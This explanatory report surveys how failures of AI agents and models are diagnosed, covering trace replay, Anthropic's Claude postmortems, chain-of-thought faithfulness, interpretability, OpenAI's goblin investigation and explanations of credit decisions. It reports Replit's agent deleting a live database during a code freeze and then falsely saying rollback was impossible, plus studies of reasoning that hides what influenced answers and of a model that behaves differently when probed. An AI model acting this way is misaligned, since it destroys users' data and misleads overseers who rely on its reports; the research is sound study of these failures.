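The 550 scripted scenarios come from Wang's *AgentTrace* (2026), and 51 of them concern customer service. Wang's tool ranks steps mainly by their position in the trace, and position alone found 87.3% of the faults. But Wang had put 60% of the faults in steps 2 and 3. Wang argues that early decisions matter disproportionately in real systems too, which is plausible, but confirming it would require a test on real customer-service logs. The natural failures in Who&When and TraceElephant come from research questions and programming tasks, so they can't serve as that test.

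### Testing the cause by replay

All these methods judge a step mainly by reading about it afterwards, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this cannot establish a cause. For example, a reader may blame a failure on the agent not checking its work, although earlier researchers found that missing checks are also common in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want an experiment like the one that ends a conventional debugging session, to tell causes apart from things that merely accompany failure.

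Suppose an agent retrieved an outdated policy at step 6 and wrongly refused a refund at step 9. An engineer would restore the system to its state after step 6 and let the agent continue from there 50 times with its history unchanged and 50 times with the current policy replacing the old one in its history. If the agent refuses in 45 of the runs with the old policy but only 5 of the runs with the current one, the outdated policy was a cause.

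Both groups need many runs. If an agent gets a request wrong 40% of the time, a single rerun after a useless change will still succeed 60% of the time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes this point about rerunning whole tasks, where a success may be due to luck rather than to fixing the fault.

The replay must also start from the right state, which can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in 24 states, with tool calls failing at random at a rate of either 5% or 20%. They then restored five copies of each snapshot. The copies had the same hash (a short code computed from the data that changes if the data changes) as the original, and the five always behaved identically to one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

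The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the original. Before the fix, the copies matched each other, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact.

The experiment used a fixed script as the agent instead of a language model. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so the differences never changed the final result. The experiment therefore shows that a replay can silently differ from the original, but not that this would lead engineers to the wrong cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who uses replay to explain a failure should report how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run. For rented models, where exact repetition may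 be impossible, they would accept a comparison of results over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, makes such comparisons, but its tests used only artificial cases.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did put a model in the loop. They studied natural failures of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that T-Tech adapted. For each of 47 failed runs, they restored the state after various steps and let the agent continue many times. The share of successes estimates V(t), the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from step t. The loss at that step is

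loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose the chance of success is 60% at the start, 55% after step 1, 10% after step 2 and zero after step 3. The losses are 5, 45 and 10 percentage points, which total 60, so step 2 accounts for three quarters of the failure. Responsibility can therefore be divided among the steps, whereas under Who&When's definition it falls on only one.

Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read the same runs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did little better on a smaller sample, where the chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Restarting the agent at the point the measurements indicated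 raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, but restarting at a step named by a model did not help.

These results are the best evidence so far that reading a trace is a poor way to find a cause, but the researchers usually tested a named step with only 16 runs on each side, so they could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. A step can also be a real mistake without lowering the chance of success, if the agent would probably have made the same mistake later anyway.

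If an agent always misapplies a certain policy, its chance of success on tasks that depend on it is zero from the start, so no step can lower it. The Qwen agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 tasks. For tasks like these, engineers need to examine the prompt, documents, tools or model instead of looking for a bad step.

Replay also takes a lot of work. Each failure needed 331 continuations on average, and the researchers could replay only 74% of the runs they tried, even though the tasks ran in isolated containers with no network. A customer-service run also depends on the carrier's tracking system, the bank's records as they stood that day, and the customer, whose next message someone would have to simulate. A company might do this for a serious dispute or a recurring fault, but probably not for every complaint.

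### Anthropic's two postmortems

The search for a bad step or a flaw in the model sometimes starts from a wrong assumption. Twice within eight months, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and both times the company traced the problem to something other than the models' weights.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025 in the systems that run Claude models. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted the choice of tokens. The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

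*A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary, explains why the symptoms were confusing. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. The wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The compiler bug behaved differently depending on the operations around it and on whether debugging tools were on, much like a heisenbug. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations had missed the problems and that its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

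A business that used one of these models for customer support could have seen its answers get worse without having changed anything. Its own traces would have shown the bad replies but not the compiler's role in them.

The complaints in 2026 were about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes them to three separate changes.

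| Change | In effect | Result | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster replies |
| New code to clear old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | The bug needed a session idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
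| Limits on reply length added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Poorer coding | The evaluations in use showed no regression |

The bug in the middle row is the clearest example of a conventional fault that looked like a failing of the model. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that later steps can draw on the reasons for earlier ones. To reduce the processing needed to resume a session after a long break, programmers wrote code to clear the old reasoning once, but by mistake it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything. The bug probably also caused complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the server had to process more text from scratch.

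The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company called the conditions for the bug a corner case, but they were routine for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 long-idle sessions open when the explanation appeared. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

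Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. The caching bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) puts the whole period of complaints at six weeks. Anthropic credits users who sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

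Customers who reached the same models directly, through Anthropic's programming interface, were not affected, which suggested that the fault was in the code and settings around the model. Deployers can run a similar check by sending the model the same conversation with and without their own system prompt, retrieval and filters.

The length limits fall between the two kinds of software. They were written in ordinary, readable text, which told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had revealed no harm. Anthropic found the problem by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. This is much like testing successive versions of a program. The engineers learned which instruction to remove, but not why a word limit had made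 the model worse at writing code.

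## Finding out why a model behaves as it does

Replays and prompt tests can show which step or instruction led to a failure, but not why the model responded to it that way. In conventional software, the faulty line usually explains the failure, as "fewer than 30 days" did in the refund code. A learned model has no such line, so investigators can ask the model for its reasons, examine the numbers inside it, or review the record of its training.

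### Asking the model

In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, despite a freeze that should have prevented any changes to the project. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies listed unauthorized commands, described panic at empty query results and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

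Lemkin also asked the agent about recovering the data. It replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to Lemkin's posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The rollback worked, and The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

When a user asks a chatbot why it did something, the program gives the model the conversation so far, ending with the question, and the model generates a likely continuation, as it does for any other message. It has no stored list of reasons to consult. The answer may well be correct, since the conversation often contains good clues. Lemkin could check the list of commands against the logs and test the statement about rollback by trying it. But he could not confirm the panic from any log. People who delete a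 database often write that they panicked, so a model may produce those words whatever happened inside it.

The way a user asks also affects the answer. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin berated the agent and had it write an apology to Replit's support staff. A user who demands a confession will probably get one. Random sampling adds further variation. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) warns that a model may describe its own abilities slightly differently each time it gets the same prompt.

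A model may have no better access to its own reasons than an outsider does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) with questions about edits to a prompt, such as whether a model would still make a certain mistake if the user renamed two variables. They had already tried each edit many times, so they knew the right answers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves, and larger models may differ.

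The same researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in free text. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

Replit could make a repeat less likely without knowing why the agent had acted as it did. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

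### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. If the deployer logs this passage, it is better evidence than an explanation the model gives in response to a complaint, because the model wrote it before answering. But it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

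Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added remark that, say, a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The faithfulness rate is therefore

rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

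The rates at which models acknowledged hints in 2025 were mostly low. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints from 0% to 59% of the time, depending on the type of hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, never exceeded 7%. Researchers at Anthropic then found overall rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

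Rates in 2026 are often higher but vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

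Young also searched for words that acknowledge the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. A customer who sees only the answer would therefore usually not learn about an influence that is recorded in the company's log. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers may omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

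In business systems, much of what influences a model arrives through tools, as a customer's file or a retrieved document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, together with evidence of the user's own leanings, such as a profile or some emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured how often an answer followed the user's leanings without any statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring it:

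unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the leaning × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the leaning and the reasoning records this in 60% of those, the influence goes unrecorded in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. For all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came through a tool.

A deployer may not be able to solve this with an instruction. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between tools and user messages shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the reasoning became less open about the user's messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

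The questions concerned politics, ethics and similar matters, not refunds, and another language model did the scoring. Rates of acknowledgment were higher throughout when a second model did the scoring, but the main findings were the same. An agent's reasoning would probably also tend to omit the influence of a note in a customer's file, though this would need to be tested on customer-service cases.

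An engineer also can't use unfaithful reasoning as a sign that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. Written reasoning is most useful as a source of possible causes to test. If it mentions an outdated policy, an engineer can replace the policy and try again, but the policy may be the cause even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

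### Looking inside the model

A model's weights stay fixed while it processes a token, but it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Many of these come from neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number. If researchers knew what each activation represented, they could follow a computation from the prompt to the answer. The field that studies this is called interpretability.

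For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate the first using many more units, called features, most of which are inactive at any moment. A feature is often easier to label than a neuron, with labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

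In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such a replacement for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

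They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it output "Sacramento". This resembles pausing a program and changing a variable to see whether that affects the result.

However, the method succeeds much less often than a debugger does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model also differs from the original, so each graph is a hypothesis until an experiment on the original supports it.

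In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers mostly do not need a second model. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

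On this account, many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

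Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had presented a way to trace computations directly through neurons.

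Explanations can be long even when the neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders also cannot tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

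A company investigating a complaint needs to know what caused a particular error, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and asked it to predict whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations and describe them. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of two other strong models given the same task.

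The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The test excluded methods that alter activations, such as Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, because those are close to running the edit itself. The test predates the neuron studies of late 2026, so newer tools may do better.

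These tools help with behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, probably because such training leaves activations unrelated to the prompt. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It is harder to explain why a support bot misreads an ordinary policy page, because everything active inside the model may look relevant.

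Researchers can also find patterns where none exist. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses using standard statistical methods. They point to interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation of an error is therefore more convincing if the same method does not produce an equally good one for an untrained network.

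### Searching the training record

Training-data attribution means estimating which parts of a model's training made a given output more likely. For a single training example z, one definition of its influence is

influence of z = log P(output | trained on all the data) − log P(output | trained on all the data except z)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the output. A positive value means that z made the output more likely. Measuring this directly would require training the model again for every example, which is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers use approximations or look for suspicious groups of examples. They can ask the same question about a reward, the score that steers later training.

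Sometimes a fault in the training data is easy to recognise once someone looks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. An interpretability tool had suggested this explanation, but Claude Opus could also guess it from a description of the behaviour.

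OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a search for the cause of a model's behavior. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

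With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of which was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. Its researchers looked at reinforcement learning, the stage at which rewards shape the model. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

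This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose in nearly the same proportion. The company had applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but the behaviour had spread beyond it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which high rewards for outputs with creature words led the model to produce more of them, and some of these outputs became training examples for later rounds. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

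OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins.

For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which says the model must never mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The public saw the instruction first. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier that week. The instruction suppressed the words in one product but did not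 change the model's weights.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is strong but incomplete. It includes the concentration in one setting, the comparison of outputs for the same task, and the parallel rise during training. A decisive test would be to train the same model twice, once with the reward and once without, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for playful, nerdy writing favoured goblins over other jokes.

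The investigation still goes further than the guesswork that Kane's essay describes. OpenAI traced this habit to a particular reward, but had unusual advantages in doing so. Mentions of goblins are easy to count and rare in ordinary answers. Most of them came from one setting with its own reward, and OpenAI had the outputs, scores and examples from several generations of models. Even so, about four months passed between the first measurements and the end of the Nerdy personality.

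An invented returns policy offers few of these advantages. It may appear only once, in ordinary words, and a single reward is unlikely to have caused it. Kalai and colleagues describe a general tendency to guess, and if that is the cause, it comes from a large part of the training. A developer would have more chance of tracing a recurring error, such as a model that repeatedly offers refunds in a particular phrase.

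### What a deployer can investigate

Most of these methods require access that a company renting a model does not have.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A conversation with it | Anyone |
| Reading its reasoning | The reasoning passages | A deployer, if the provider supplies them |
| Editing the prompt and counting the results | The ability to send many prompts | Any deployer |
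| Tracing activations | The weights | The developer, or a deployer that uses an open-weight model |
| Training-data attribution | Training data, rewards and, ideally, saved versions of the model | The developer; a deployer only for training it did itself |

T-Tech, which trained an open Qwen model further, can examine the weights and knows its own training conversations and scoring formula. It could therefore look for a habit that its own training introduced, but it could not trace a habit back to the data that the Qwen team used.

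Editing the prompt is the most useful method for a deployer that rents its model. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a system that collects 30 replies to the same prompt. An investigating model picks out an unexpected behaviour in the replies, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new replies after each to measure how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges whether the results support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about $1–2, and cheaper investigating models reduce this by more than 90%.

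In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the range of results as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". This showed, without an examination of the model's internals, that the misleading names were a cause of the error.

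Some of the causes were instructions like those deployers write. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its system prompt required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. A deployer could use the same procedure to find and rewrite a rule like this.

Measuring an edit's effect on a rare error takes more replies. Suppose a bot invents a policy in 10% of replies and an edit reduces this to 5%. In 30 replies before the edit and 30 after, the expected counts are three errors and one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. A deployer needs about 435 replies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, even where the measured effects of the edits are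 sound.

The method identifies what in the input triggers a behaviour, but some behaviours have no specific trigger. One model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB, a programming language. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so investigators could only conclude that the model had a strong default. Similarly, a company using GPT-5.5 could have removed its own system prompt, found that goblins still appeared, and concluded that the habit came from the model. Only OpenAI had the records needed to trace the habit to the reward.

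## Giving customers reasons for a decision

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward, which caused the habit but did not justify it. A cause is something without which the output would have been different or less likely. A justification is a rule that the company is entitled to apply, together with the facts that make it apply to the case.

Suppose the shop with the 30-day returns policy gets a jacket back on day 35. The refund code refuses the refund, and the 30-day rule both causes and justifies the refusal. When the faulty version of the code refuses a return on day 30, the cause is just as easy to find, but the refusal isn't justified. A fraud model might refuse the claim for the day-35 jacket largely because of the customer's postcode. If staff then noticed that the jacket was five days late, they could defend the refusal, but only with a reason that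 had played no part in it.

An engineer needs to know what caused a decision to change the result. A customer who has been refused needs a justification specific enough to check. It should state which facts the company used, so that the customer can tell whether they are true, and what would have led to a different decision. A regulator needs both the cause and the justification, and needs to know that they match, because a company could otherwise give customers a lawful explanation for a decision it made on unlawful grounds.

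### Scorecards and learned scores

With a coded scorecard, people decide which facts count and how many points each is worth. The program adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. The decision depends only on that comparison, so a lender can find the reason for a refusal directly from the scorecard.

The student-loan company Earnest once used such a scorecard for refinancing, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document. People chose its variables and weights on the hypothesis that these would predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with an applicant's college.

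A readable rule can still be a bad one. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest, which removed the variable from its model in September 2017, denies the allegations. It settled the case for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Anyone with the card could see that an applicant's college had lowered their score, but the card could not show whether it was justified to base a loan decision on how other people from the same college repaid their loans.

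A machine-learning model's score often depends on hundreds of inputs, and each input can change how much the others matter. The company can record every input and the exact score, but the calculation is far too long to give to a customer as a reason, so the company runs a second calculation to summarise the first. The summary may be an attribution, which divides the score among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to differ to change the outcome.

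### Two signals and one refused refund

Suppose a shop uses a model to score refund claims for fraud and refuses any claim that scores above 50. The model uses two signals. Signal A is three or more claims in the past 90 days, and signal B is a delivery address that differs from the billing address.

| Signals present | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | Refund |
| A only | 30 | Refund |
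| B only | 20 | Refund |
| A and B | 70 | Refusal |

A customer with both signals scores 70, which is 60 points more than a customer with neither. The most popular way to divide those 60 points comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share the proceeds of a joint effort. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a widely used tool called SHAP. The method adds the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

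A added first: 30 − 10 = 20; A added after B: 70 − 20 = 50; average = 35

B added first: 20 − 10 = 10; B added after A: 70 − 30 = 40; average = 25

The Shapley values are therefore 35 for A and 25 for B, which add up to 60 as they should. With only two signals, the shop could print the whole rule instead. If a and b are 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent,

score = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

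The last term is the 30 points that the combination itself adds. Shapley's method splits these equally, giving 20 + 15 to A and 10 + 15 to B, so the attribution doesn't show that the model mostly reacts to the two signals together. With 30 signals there are more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts specific to one type of model.

Without A, the score would fall by 50, to 20, although a customer might take "35 points for A" to mean that it would fall by 35. This misreading can lead the customer to expect the wrong result. If the shop refused claims scoring above 40, the claim without B would score 30 and the customer would get the refund. Subtracting B's 25 points from the original score would give 45, which wrongly suggests that the claim would still fail.

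Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because they report what the model would do with different inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* so that people could understand and contest a decision without having to follow the algorithm. In the example, removing A reduces the score to 20 and removing B reduces it to 30. The shop could therefore truthfully tell the customer that the refund would have gone through either with fewer recent claims or with matching addresses.

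The shop has some power over the customer because it chooses which reason to give. Suppose the addresses differ only because an employee mistyped one. A customer who hears about the address can correct it and get the refund, but one who hears only about the number of claims may give up. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) discuss this power in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They also point out that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that the model may change before the person has acted.

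Attributions depend on another choice, the baseline with which the method compares the customer. The values of 35 and 25 come from a comparison with someone who has neither signal. Compared with a customer who has A only, the refused customer differs just in B, so B gets all 40 points of the difference and A gets none. SHAP often averages over a group of real customers. If 60% of them have neither signal and 40% have A only, the values are

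A: 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 = 21

B: 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 40 = 31

B is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the customer has changed. Both rankings are correct, but one explains why this customer scored higher than someone with a clean record, and the other explains why they scored higher than the average claimant.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on several datasets, including one of loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed often encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them, so some relied on a favourite method. A disagreement doesn't prove that either method has miscalculated, but a customer who receives one list of reasons can't tell whether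 another method would have produced a different one.

A company could also use an explanation to hide the real cause. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on artificial variations of a person's data, many of which do not resemble any real person. The researchers built a lending model that judged real applicants by gender but switched to a harmless fact about the loan when it detected an artificial one. The explanations then often named the harmless fact.

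This shows that deliberate deception is possible, but not that lenders practise it. An honest company has a related problem if the method tests the model on impossible accounts, such as one that opened yesterday and already has 40 past orders. The model's training included no examples like these, so the result may have little to do with how it treats real customers.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are least useful in a dispute. The company and the refused customer want different things, and the company chooses the method, baseline and settings, so it can pick the explanation that flatters it most. An engineer who explains a model to debug it has no motive to do this.

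Practical tests have been less discouraging. FinRegLab, a research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools on credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified what drove a complex model's refusals, although quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. A lender can run a similar check by testing whether changing the inputs named in an explanation alters the decision more often than changing other inputs does.

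### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that companies should not need these methods for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she recommends interpretable models, which people can follow directly. Training can still choose the weights, but the model must keep a simple form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few readable parts.

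Rudin objects to explanations that use a simple model to imitate a complex one. If the imitation always agreed with the original, the company would not need the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected cannot tell which group they are in. This objection does not apply directly to Shapley values, which can be exact, but an exact value may still omit what a customer needs, as with the 30 points for the combination of A and B.

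Rudin also disputes that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table, such as income and payment history. Many models often fit such data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In 2018, Rudin's team entered a competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked contestants to build a complex model of loan repayment and explain it. The team instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the complex models the team had tried.

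More recent comparisons mostly support this, with some reservations. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. These interpretable models add up a separate curve for each input, and some can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, like the 30ab in the refund score. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, ranked a leading method of this type below the best complex methods.

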